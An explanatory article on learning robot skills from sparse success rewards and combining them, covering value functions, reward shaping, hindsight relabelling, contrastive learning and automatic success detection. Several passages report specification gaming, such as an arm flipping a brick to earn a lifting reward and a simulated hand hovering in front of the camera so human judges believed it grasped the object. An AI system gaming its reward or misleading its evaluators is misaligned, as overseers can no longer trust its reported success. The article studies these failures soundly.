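# Learning reusable robot skills from sparse rewards and combining them for new tasks without further practice

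## Skills, success signals and the promise of combining them

Skill composition is an approach to robot learning in which a robot first learns a collection of short behaviours, such as putting one block on top of another, and then combines them in sequence to do tasks it never practised. In the strictest version, the robot learns without demonstrations and receives only a 1 after a successful attempt or a 0 after a failed one. Researchers call this a sparse reward, as opposed to a shaped reward, which also gives credit for partial progress.

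Combining learned skills is attractive mostly because it could reduce practice on physical robots, which is slow and can harm people or damage fragile equipment nearby. If a robot could practise a modest set of skills once and calculate how to do the rest, each new task would need almost no further practice. Pierrot, Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control*, make this case for a method that needs no human demonstrations, and recommend it for settings where interaction is "costly or even dangerous". Whether this works depends on several assumptions that can fail separately, and some terms must be defined before stating them.

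### Copying people or learning from reward

*A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) divides robot learning into two families. In one, cameras or motion sensors record a person performing the task, and the robot learns to reproduce the movement from these recordings, called demonstrations. In the other, reinforcement learning, the robot tries things, receives a reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour.

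Copying has become a central method for manipulation, the branch of robotics concerned with handling objects. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source software library for robot learning, presents it as the pragmatic alternative to reinforcement learning on real machines, because nobody has to design a reward and the robot runs fewer risks while exploring. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) adds that copying avoids long periods of interaction with the environment. But copying requires demonstrations, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) notes that these are expensive to collect. It also explains that a copying robot makes small errors, which carry it into situations where it has no demonstration to copy.

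Reinforcement learning works without a teacher but takes many attempts, some of which will go badly. Gammelli and colleagues therefore favour it where attempts are easy to repeat and safe. The obvious case is a good simulator, which computes how the robot and the objects around it would move. Robots that learn by trial and error commonly train in simulation before using what they learned on hardware.

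### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a loop. At each step the robot observes the state, a list of numbers that describes the world at that moment, and chooses an action, such as a motor command. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

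A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. In current work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. An episode is one attempt, which runs from a starting state until success or a cut-off. The world then usually returns to a fresh starting state.

A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the whole episode, which may mean passing up reward now for more later. The value function measures this. The value of a state s under a policy π is the reward that the robot can expect to collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

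V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over all random outcomes, r₁ is the reward on the next step, and the discount γ (gamma) is usually slightly below 1. Discounting favours reaching the goal sooner. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets 1 − γ as the chance at every step that the process ends and no further reward arrives. Pierrot and colleagues set γ to 0.99 when training their block-moving skills, so that chance is one in a hundred. A single reward of 1 on the fiftieth step then adds about 0.61 to the value of the starting state, and the same reward on step 250 adds about 0.08. When success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the value of a state is roughly the chance of succeeding from there, reduced for delay.

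Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, in which s′ is the state that follows s:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γV^π(s′)]

Many learning algorithms turn this equation into an update rule that moves the estimate for each state towards the right-hand side. A success at the end of an episode therefore first raises the estimate for the state just before it, then for the state before that, and so on back towards the start. The related action value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A robot that knew Q for the best possible policy could act optimally by always picking the action with the highest Q.

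Learning such estimates is hard for two reasons. The first is the exploration problem. The robot has to try unfamiliar actions, instead of ones it already knows work, to find out which lead to reward. The second is credit assignment. When the reward comes only at the end, the robot must work out which of its many actions led to it. Both problems get worse as tasks get longer, which is much of the reason for dividing long tasks into skills.

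Some methods also learn a model of the environment, a function that predicts the next state, which lets the robot compute the likely results of actions before it moves. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) describe planning as substituting computation for interaction, and the promise of combining skills depends on that substitution. Interaction means steps the robot takes in a real or simulated environment, not steps predicted by a learned model.

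### Four blocks and two zones

Pierrot and colleagues designed a block-stacking task for AlphaNPI-X, a system that plans with learned skills. A robot arm faces a table with an orange zone, a blue zone and two blocks of each color, which start in random positions. The arm must stack the orange blocks in the orange zone and the blue blocks in the blue zone.

They built it on a simulated robot that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) at the AI company OpenAI released in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. The robot is a copy of the Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and it runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each action consists of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close its fingers, and the robot takes 25 actions a second. In the original single-object tasks, an object counts as in place when it is within five centimetres of its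 target. The reward in those tasks is 0 for success and −1 otherwise, which carries the same information as 1 and 0.

In the four-block version, the state is a list of 70 numbers giving the positions, rotations and velocities of the blocks and the robot. The arm therefore works from exact positions and never has to find a block in a camera image, which makes the task considerably easier.

The skill library, the set of skills available for combination, has two layers. An atomic skill issues motor commands for 50 steps, or two seconds, and then stops whether or not it worked. A higher-level skill calls other skills instead of issuing motor commands itself.

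| Skill | Kind | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | Atomic | 12 |
| Move one block to a zone | Atomic | 8 |
| Move both blocks of a colour to their zone | Higher-level | 2 |
| Stack both blocks of a colour in their zone | Higher-level | 2 |
| Stack all four blocks in any order | Higher-level | 1 |
| Move every block to the zone of its colour | Higher-level | 1 |
| Stack each colour in its zone | Higher-level | 1 |

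The twelve stacking skills cover every choice of one block to lift and another to put it on. The eight moving skills cover every pairing of the four blocks with the two zones.

Each skill has a precondition, which tests whether the skill may start from the current state, and a postcondition, which tests whether it has succeeded. For "stack block 1 on block 2", the precondition requires that nothing is on block 2. The postcondition requires block 1 to be on block 2 and the other blocks to be where they were, within a small tolerance. The reward is 1 if the state satisfies the postcondition and 0 otherwise.

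The last skill in the table is the whole task. To perform it, the robot can call "stack the orange blocks in their zone", which moves one orange block to the orange zone and stacks the other on top, and then do the same for blue. This takes four atomic skills, 200 motor commands and eight seconds of movement, but only two decisions at the top level. Even without the middle layer, four choices from 20 atomic skills give 160,000 possible sequences, few enough for a computer to search. A computer can't list every possible sequence of 200 motor commands, because each command consists of four continuous numbers. The order of the skills still matters. If the arm stacks the orange blocks before either is in the zone, the pile will be in the wrong place, and the library contains no skill for moving a pile.

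Klissarov and colleagues compare a library of skills with a software library. A programmer can call a function without needing to know how it works, and can combine a few functions into many different programs. Planning researchers had used actions at several time scales, an idea called temporal abstraction, since the early 1970s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea a compact form in reinforcement learning, using a unit of behaviour they named an option. From about 2015, deep reinforcement learning, which represents values and policies with neural networks, made it possible to learn such units for far larger state spaces.

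### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for solving new tasks without practising them runs as follows.

1. A robot can learn useful skills from success signals alone.
2. Each skill works from the states that the other skills leave behind.
3. A model can predict the outcomes of skills well enough to plan with.
4. Skills in the library are enough to express the new task, and there is a way to check its success.
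5. What the robot learned holds on the machine that acts.

If all five premises hold, the robot can perform a new task without further practice, which is called zero-shot composition. A composer, which may be a search procedure, a logical formula, a planner or a language model, selects the skills and their order, and the robot carries them out. The premises ensure that a working combination exists and that the composer can identify it in advance. Finding it may still take a lot of computing, but this causes no wear or damage to the robot or its surroundings.

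A robot still needs practice to learn the skills. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering how a problem divides into skills can take more experience than solving that one problem directly. The extra practice is worthwhile for a robot that will face many related tasks, but a robot with a single job may be better off just learning that job.

Premise 1 is most plausible when skills are short. An arm that moves at random for two seconds has some chance of pushing a block into a zone. The chance that it sorts and stacks four blocks in eight seconds is almost zero, and every attempt at the full task earns a reward of 0 until one succeeds. The chance of stacking a single block lies in between, and this skill is a harder test than pushing of whether a success signal alone is enough.

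Skills that work in isolation may still fail in sequence. Sutton and colleagues note that one behaviour can end in a state where the next is not allowed to start. Even a state that meets the next skill's precondition can be unfamiliar to the robot. The precondition "nothing sits on block 2" does not specify where the gripper is, how fast it is moving or whether the last skill left block 2 slightly askew. A robot that has practised only from tidy starting positions may fail from such states. The chance of failure also grows with the number of skills. If four skills each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole sequence succeeds about 66% of the time, and less often if an untidy ending makes the next skill more likely to fail.

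The composer predicts the results of skills with an outcome model, which takes the current state and the name of a skill and predicts the state after the whole skill has run, without simulating the steps in between. The four-block task then needs four predictions, whereas a step-by-step model would need 200, each starting from the errors of the one before. Klissarov and colleagues give this as a main reason to plan with extended behaviours. The accuracy needed depends on the task. An error of two centimetres hardly matters when placing a block in the middle of a zone, but it can make a block fall off a stack.

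Premise 4 concerns what the library leaves out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reliably open doors but encounters a stuck one. The stuck door needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a robot free to choose its own motor commands might discover, but no combination of the existing skills will produce it. Likewise, no combination of skills in the four-block library will turn a block on its side. Each skill also needs a test for success. With exact positions, a few lines of code can check that an orange block sits on another orange block inside the orange zone. It is much less obvious how to write such a test for a tidy kitchen. Pierrot and colleagues specified both the library and its tests in advance, and they acknowledge that this is a strong requirement.

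The last premise holds automatically in the simulator, as in the four-block task, where the same simulated arm both learns and acts. On a physical robot, the friction differs, commands arrive late, and the positions of the blocks are estimates from a camera. Sim-to-real transfer means using on a physical robot what was learned in a simulator. It puts the other premises at risk too, because a skill that now ends a little differently leaves the next one to start from a different state and no longer matches the model that predicted its outcome.

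## What a success-only reward tells a learner, and what it leaves out

Whether a robot can learn useful skills from success signals alone, the first of the five premises, depends on what counts as success. For skills that move objects, the usual definition compares where the objects are with where they should be:

R(s, g) = 1 if ‖h(s) − g‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the state, g is the goal, and h picks out the numbers in the state that matter for the task. The double bars mean distance, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. Pierrot and colleagues define the reward for their atomic skills this way, with an h that extracts the positions of the four blocks, so only 12 of the 70 numbers in the state affect the reward. The tolerance depends on the task. The Fetch tasks allow five centimetres, but Plappert and colleagues require an accuracy of one centimetre and 0.1 radians (about six degrees)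 when a robotic hand turns a block in its palm.

A sparse reward is given in few states, whereas a delayed reward arrives late. If a designer rewards a robot arm only at the end of each attempt, according to how close the block ended up to its target, the reward is delayed but not sparse, because a near miss gets more than a wide one. A shaped reward is given for progress along the way. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) describes an intermediate case, the semi-sparse reward, which is the number of the stage that the robot has reached. A robot opening a cabinet then gets more once it has grasped the handle, but nothing extra for moving its gripper closer. A robot can also practise with no task reward, for example by seeking out states it has not visited before, but then nothing marks one outcome as more useful than another.

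### Three stacks in a row

Suppose an untrained arm stacks one particular block on another by chance once in 1,000 episodes, and a task requires three such stacks in a row. If the three chances are independent, and each stack gets as much time as it had on its own, the arm completes the whole task about once in a billion episodes. At two seconds per stack, the first reward would take an average of about 190 years of continuous practice. If the arm practises the three stacks as separate skills, it needs on average 3,000 attempts, or 100 minutes, to succeed once at each. Each first success gives the learning algorithm a reward to learn from, though the arm has not yet learned the skill.

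Until its first success, the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. If every value estimate starts at zero and every reward is zero, the Bellman update replaces zeros with zeros, and all actions look equally good. When success is rare, the outcome of each attempt also carries little information on average. It carries one bit if success and failure are equally likely, about 0.011 bits if the chance of success is one in 1,000, and about 0.00000003 bits if the chance is one in a billion.

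Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that a success-only reward could teach a simulated arm two short tasks but not the longer task that combined them. The short tasks were lifting a Lego Duplo brick at least three centimetres off the table and stacking a brick that was already in the gripper onto another. An episode lasted 7.5 seconds, and the arm received a reward of 1 in states where it had achieved the task. In the best configuration, the first successful policies appeared after about 2,000 episodes for lifting and 1,300 for stacking. When the arm had to pick up the brick and then stack it, it learned nothing, because random movement was very unlikely to produce the success it needed to learn from.

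The algorithm also mattered. With one neural network update per simulator step, the arm had made no visible progress on stacking after a million steps, but with 40 updates per step, it learned to stack in about 200,000. Whether a success-only reward is enough to learn a short skill can therefore depend on how thoroughly the algorithm uses its data.

### Partial credit and how it goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to reward partial progress. If the arm is rewarded for the first stack, it can learn that stack before it completes the second, so the waiting times add up instead of multiplying. Popov and colleagues tried this on the full task, adding one kind of reward at a time.

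| Reward for the full task | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for a finished stack | No learning |
| Also 0.25 for lifting the brick | Learns to grasp, but very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick | Learns to grasp sooner, but does not go on to stack |
| Also payments that grow as the fingers near the brick and the brick nears the stack | Learns the full task |

With the full set of rewards, the arm learned the task in under ten million steps, which would take 16 robots less than ten hours. The best policies for the full task succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

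Several reward designs failed before one worked. In one, the arm learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was no good for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward depended on the height of a badly chosen reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the reward used the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise without a grasp by turning the brick upside down. They use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal objective but not the intended one.

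A success-only reward can contain the same mistake that led to the flipped brick, which is often used as a warning about shaping. Having the brick three centimetres above the table earned partial credit in the full task, but it was the entire definition of success in the grasping task. If the height had been measured from the wrong point on the brick, a robot learning only to grasp could have earned a perfect score by flipping it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a stricter test for the finished stack that also requires the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

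A success-only reward leaves fewer places to make a mistake than a hand-written shaped reward. Mu and colleagues report that the hand-written shaped reward for opening a cabinet door takes more than 100 lines of code, with ten candidate terms and many constants to tune. Their method learns a shaped reward from two yes-or-no tests, which check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open far enough.

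A shaped reward can favour a poor strategy even when it contains no mistake. Plappert and colleagues give the example of a hand that should grip an object well before rotating it. A reward for reducing the remaining angle favours rotating it straight away. They compared success-only and distance-based rewards on their arm and hand tasks. The success-only reward did better with hindsight relabelling, which turns failed attempts into successes at other goals, but the distance-based reward was usually easier to learn from without it. They suggest that distance-based rewards bias the learner towards one strategy, and that a value function is simpler to learn when it only has to separate success from failure than when it must also reproduce distances and angles. The case for success-only rewards in robotics therefore depends heavily on having another way to solve the exploration problem.

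### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which kind of partial credit is safe. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on their paper also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how partial credit can go wrong. In his example, a cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains a point from each round trip and can score more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning system for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The system rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around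 the starting point.

The fix is to charge for lost progress at the same rate. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the cyclist's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, and there is no discounting, a step forward earns an extra 3 points and a step back loses an extra 3. These cancel over a round trip, which still loses 2 points in total, as it would without the added reward.

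The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an attempt of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In a long attempt with γ below 1, the first term fades away. The second depends only on the starting state, which the robot can't change. For the action values this gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

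where Q′ includes the extra reward. The subtracted term is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, and policies that were nearly optimal remain so. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

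Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but it may not help the robot find that policy any faster. The ideal potential would be the best policy's value function, but a designer who knew that function would already have solved the problem. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't get it but starts with its action values set to the potential. Shaping therefore supplies a first guess at the action values, and a poor guess can slow learning.

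Discounting shrinks the final term less when a skill is short. For a 50-step skill with γ = 0.99, the final term is still about 0.6 times the potential of the last state. Different policies end in different states, so this term can change which policy is best unless the designer sets the potential to zero once the attempt is over.

The cancellation can also make training unstable, as Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Pixels*, which learns potentials for a real Franka arm from five demonstrations. An attempt that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns almost the same total as one that never grasps it. The guarantee requires equal totals because both attempts failed, but this made it hard for the learner to give credit for partial success. Xu and colleagues added milestones that lock in progress once the robot has made it, in a form that they prove still preserves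 the best policy.

Finally, the guarantee means that shaping won't correct flaws in the designer's original reward. If the original success test accepts a flipped brick, the best policy with shaping will still flip bricks.

### Who decides that the robot succeeded

In a simulator, the success test can read the positions of the block and its target directly, but on a real robot something has to measure them. Popov and colleagues note that locating their bricks outside the simulator would require extra instruments. The alternatives to measuring positions are a person who watches and presses a key, a classifier that labels camera images as success or failure, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

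Any method of detecting success can be wrong, and when real successes are rare, even a low rate of false successes can send most rewards to failures. Suppose a beginner succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a detector catches every success but wrongly accepts 1% of failures. About ten out of every eleven rewards then go to failures. Training makes this worse, because the robot repeats whatever earned a reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it believed it had grasped the object. Mu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on a fixed set of images has a similar weakness, because a learning robot will reach states the images don't cover.

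Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, measured how well a vision-language model judges success. On a simulated task of closing a tap, the model was right 42% of the time when it saw only the current image, and every time when it also saw the starting scene and an image of the finished task. But its accuracy depended on the robot's pose. The model made no mistakes when the arm was close to a pose in the expert videos. When the arm was in an unfamiliar pose, the model answered "success" for 20% of successes and 20% of failures, so its answer gave no information about whether the robot had succeeded.

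Their system therefore tries to send the model only images that it can judge. For each episode, a video generator produces a clip of the task going well from the actual starting scene. The system compares the robot's camera images with the end of that clip. If none is similar enough, it gives a reward of 0 without calling the model. Otherwise it sends the closest camera image to the model, GPT-5.5, which outputs 1 or 0. This worked better than sending the last image of every episode, in which the arm may block the view. The system outperformed five other learned rewards on 12 simulated tasks. It also worked on three tasks with a real Franka arm, where people intervened to help during training.

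The result is encouraging for automatic success tests, but the system does not learn from success alone. It needs three to five expert videos of each task to adapt the video generator. It also adds a shaped reward for following the generated clip, and Liu and colleagues found that learning was inefficient without it. HIL-SERL, a 2025 system for training real robots with human help, offers a simpler option. Liu and colleagues describe it as using a small image classifier to provide a yes-or-no reward.

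Other recent work trains a model to estimate progress instead of success. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such models on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, giving a point whenever a model's estimate reached a new high. With four earlier models, the failed attempt earned between 82% and 97% as much as the successful one. With their own model, which ignores images it can't confidently match to a single demonstration, it earned 50% as much. Without the confidence check, it earned 1.89 times as much. One pair of attempts can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a robot could easily collect most of the reward without folding the cloth.

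Yet their progress reward also beat a success-only reward on real robots. They started with a general-purpose policy already trained on demonstrations, gave it 30 practice attempts per task, and then tested each resulting policy 30 times. With the progress reward, the robots picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, against 9 with the success-only reward, and handed an object from one arm to the other in 14, against 5. When practice is this limited, rewarding partial progress may be worth some risk that the policy learns to exploit the reward.

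Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, derive partial credit from the success signal itself. At each moment of a robot's attempt, their model predicts how likely the attempt is to succeed. Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. This is the Bellman recursion without discounting, so the model learns a value function. Using its predictions as rewards raised success rates by 20–26% on real robots. The reward model needs no demonstrations, although the policies it improved had learned from them. It needs a correct success label at the end of each attempt, and training spreads any error in that label back over the earlier steps. The reward at each step is the predicted probability minus 1, which does not have the potential-based form, so the guarantee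 of Ng and colleagues does not apply.

In a skill library like AlphaNPI-X's, a faulty success test also causes problems after training, because the same test serves as the skill's postcondition.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose an arm puts a block in the right place and knocks a glass off the table on the way. The reward is still 1, because h(s) contains the position of the block and nothing about the glass. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, separates the reward a learner receives from a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. A problem in which the two differ is a specification problem, and better learning does not solve it. The postconditions of Pierrot and colleagues offer some protection because they require the other blocks to stay where they were. A designer can add a similar condition for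 the glass, but has to think of it first, and a test of the final state will still miss damage that does not appear in the recorded numbers.

The tolerance also affects how many episodes begin with the task already done. In the current version of the Fetch task, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Pick And Place*, the block starts somewhere in a square with sides of 30 centimetres, and the simulator draws the target's horizontal position from the same square. When the target is at table height, up to 9% of episodes begin with the block close enough to count as a success if the tolerance is five centimetres, and up to 35% if it is ten. *ARCHER* (2018), a study of hindsight relabelling, even calls a yes-or-no reward "dense" when the target region is large. A generous tolerance makes exploration easier, much as shaping does, by rewarding states that are only near the goal. But it does so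 by redefining the task, and a robot that has learned to get within ten centimetres earns no extra reward for coming closer. Success rates from two experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the tolerances match.

The goal can also provide much of the information missing from the reward. When AlphaNPI-X calls "stack block 2 on block 3", a hand-written component called the goal-setter converts the instruction into target coordinates for the blocks, which the policy receives as input. Since the policy also receives the blocks' current positions, it can work out the direction and distance still to go, the same information a distance-based reward would use. It still has to learn that reducing the distance is worthwhile and how to do it, but this is much easier than learning from a camera image and the instruction "tidy up", even if the reward is equally sparse.

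Popov and colleagues gave their arm similar help by including the distance and direction from its fingers to the brick in its observations. When they left this out, the arm needed two to three times as much practice, although it could in principle have calculated both from its joint angles and the brick's position.

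## How atomic skills are learned without demonstrations

Several methods help a robot reach its first success sooner without demonstrations. Some get more information from failed attempts, and others change what the robot practises or where it starts. How well each method supports the first premise depends on what it needs besides the success signal.

### One policy for many goals

An arm that has learned to put a block at one fixed spot is of little use when the spot changes. A goal-conditioned policy therefore takes the goal g as an extra input and tries to reach whichever goal it receives. AlphaNPI-X's atomic skills work this way. The action value takes the goal as well, so Q(s, a, g) obeys the same Bellman equation as before, with the goal in every term:

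Q(s, a, g) = E[R(s′, g) + γQ(s′, π(s′, g), g)]

A single neural network estimates these values for all goals, so raising the estimate for one goal tends to raise it for nearby goals. An arm that can push a block 20 centimetres to the left can probably push it 22 centimetres without having tried it.

### Relabelling a failed placement

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, used this to learn from failures. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it still shows how to hit that spot.

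Suppose an arm has 50 steps to put a block at a target on the table. In centimetres from one corner of the table, the target is at (40, 20), but the block ends up at (28, 15), 13 centimetres away. The block never comes within the tolerance of five centimetres, so every step earns a reward of 0. Hindsight relabelling then works as follows.

1. The robot stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′, g) in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps that it uses for training. In step 30, say, a push moved the block from (23, 14) to (25, 14). The record of that step has r = 0 and g = (40, 20).
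2. The algorithm copies the record and replaces the goal with a position that the block reached later in the same episode, such as its final position, (28, 15).
3. It applies the success test again with the new goal. After step 30 the block was 3.2 centimetres from (28, 15), which is within the tolerance, so the copy gets r = 1.
4. Training draws records at random from the buffer, both originals and copies, and moves each estimate Q(s, a, g) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′, g), g). The estimate for this push, with (28, 15) as the goal, goes up. Earlier steps that have the same substitute goal then gain value through the Bellman equation.

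The copy is as accurate as the original because the block would have moved the same way whatever the robot was aiming for. But the robot chose the push while aiming for (40, 20), so the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. The method also needs a success test that works for any goal and a way to find which goal a state achieves. The function h(s) from the success test, which picks out the block's position, provides both.

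Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing substitute goals and found that the best was to make four or eight copies of each record, each with a goal drawn at random from later in the same episode. With four copies per original, 80% of the goals in the training data are substitutes. With more than eight copies, performance fell because too few records had the goals the robot was supposed to learn.

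### The experiments of 2017

The first test of relabelling used a puzzle without any physics. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the learner succeeds when the row matches a target. A standard algorithm could solve rows of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible arrangements) without relabelling, and rows of 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ arrangements) with it.

They then trained a simulated Fetch arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a target in the air. The box had to end within 7 centimetres of its target and the puck within 20. DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, solved none of the tasks by itself. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states helped a little with sliding and not at all with the other two. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, over at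 least 160,000 episodes per task. It also learned faster when the target changed between episodes than when it stayed the same, so practising many goals can help even if only one matters.

For the lifting task, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half of the training episodes from it. At first they could not train the task without this state, but they later found it unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), relabelling without the recorded state always failed on the lifting task. The arm apparently needed to begin with an easier version of the task, which could be created by changing either the starting states or the targets.

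The lifting policy also worked on a physical Fetch robot, where a separate neural network estimated the box's position from camera images. At first it succeeded in two of five trials and failed in the others because of small errors in the estimated position. After it was retrained in simulation with random errors of about one centimetre added to the observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Where relabelling fails

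If the gripper never touches the block, the block stays where it started. Relabelling the episode makes that position the goal, so the episode counts as a success but gives the robot no example of how to move the block.

Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a hard flick sends a puck to one of ten places at random, wherever the robot aims. The true chance of hitting each place is 10%. But each time the puck stops, the algorithm adds four records in which the place where it stopped was the goal and the flick succeeded. If the robot aims at all ten places equally often, successes make up about 82% of the records for each place, so the estimated value is far too high.

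*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Feedback* (Manela, 2020) lists three weaknesses of the method: bias, uninformative substitute goals, and difficulty with tasks that have several stages. Filtering out misleading records improved results in simulation, as did favouring substitute goals that would help the policy reach its real goals.

Tasks with several stages, such as stacking, are a problem for relabelling. If an untrained arm never gets one block on top of another, every state it reaches, and therefore every substitute goal, has both blocks on the table. The arm gets better at arranging blocks on the table, but has no example of a stack to learn from. Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, note that robots trained with relabelling still had difficulty stacking several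 objects without demonstrations.

### Learning without any reward

Contrastive reinforcement learning also treats states that the robot happened to reach as goals, but it doesn't use a reward at all. It trains a model to recognise which states tend to follow a given action. One neural network, φ (phi), turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and another, ψ (psi), turns a possible goal into a list of the same length. The score for the pair is their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

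C(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

For each training example, the algorithm takes a state and action from the replay buffer, together with a state g₁ that came later in the same episode. It mixes g₁ with states g₂ to g_N that followed other actions in the buffer. It then adjusts both networks to increase

log [ exp C(s, a, g₁) / (exp C(s, a, g₁) + … + exp C(s, a, g_N)) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true future state. With four candidates and equal scores, it is 25%. If the true state scores 2 and the others 0, it rises to 71%. A small penalty keeps the scores from growing too large. The algorithm chooses at random how far ahead to look for g₁, and γ makes near states more likely than distant ones, as in ordinary discounting.

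After training, the score is approximately

C(s, a, g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

where Q measures how likely the robot is to be at g in the discounted future, and ρ(g) (rho) measures how common g is in the buffer overall. The second term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is also the one most likely to lead to the goal. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

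The method learns from the order of events instead of a reward. Every episode, successful or not, provides correct examples of which events followed which. Training also doesn't need a tolerance for deciding whether the robot reached its goal. Someone still has to supply a goal, and researchers still need a success test to measure the robot's performance.

### Skills before the first success

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that the method could also explore. They gave a simulated Sawyer arm a single observation of the finished task as its goal in every episode. The three tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block from one bin to another and inserting a peg into a hole. A policy that moved at random never succeeded at any of these in 600,000 episodes.

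With contrastive learning, the first success came after an average of 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for the block and 15,895 for the peg. Well before that, the arm had learned to move its gripper around, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. It also learned some behaviors with no obvious use, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Training runs that differed only in their random starting weights arrived at different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it over, and in another it picked the block up and dropped it gently.

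Always aiming for the hard goal worked better than practising on easy, medium and hard goals that people had designed. It also beat a standard algorithm with either a shaped reward or hindsight relabelling. This is surprising because the score for a state the robot has never reached should be meaningless at first. Liu and colleagues (2024) had no theoretical explanation, but their experiments ruled out some possibilities. When they replaced the inner product with one large network that took the state, action and goal together, the robot no longer explored well. The policy also got worse when they trained it on the single goal alone, so the method depends on learning about many goals even though the robot only aims for one.

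### Why contact is difficult

Shen, Chuck and colleagues explained in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (June 2026) why the method often struggles with manipulation. A walking robot affects its own position at every step, and its goal is usually a position to reach. But an arm reaching for a block has no effect on the block until it makes contact. The block's movement then suddenly depends on the arm, until the arm lets go.

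Earlier theory describes contrastive learning as fitting a smooth pattern, in which one matrix A maps the representation of a state to its representation one step later, and Aⁿ does the same for n steps. This works if the same rule holds throughout. But modeling a pushed block requires one rule while nothing touches it and another during the push, plus a shift that depends on the action.

Contact is also brief, so most training pairs come from before or after it and contain little information about the push's effect. If the model's prediction of the push is slightly wrong, the error carries into every later prediction. A robot that has struck a puck can't correct the puck's path until it reaches the puck again.

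Their remedy changes only which later states the algorithm uses as positive examples. Each candidate gets the weight

w = ε + exp(−|d − c| / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the gripper and the object in that state, c is the distance at which contact is likely, and σ (sigma) sets how quickly the weight falls off on either side. The small constant ε keeps every state in play. States close to a contact therefore turn up more often in training.

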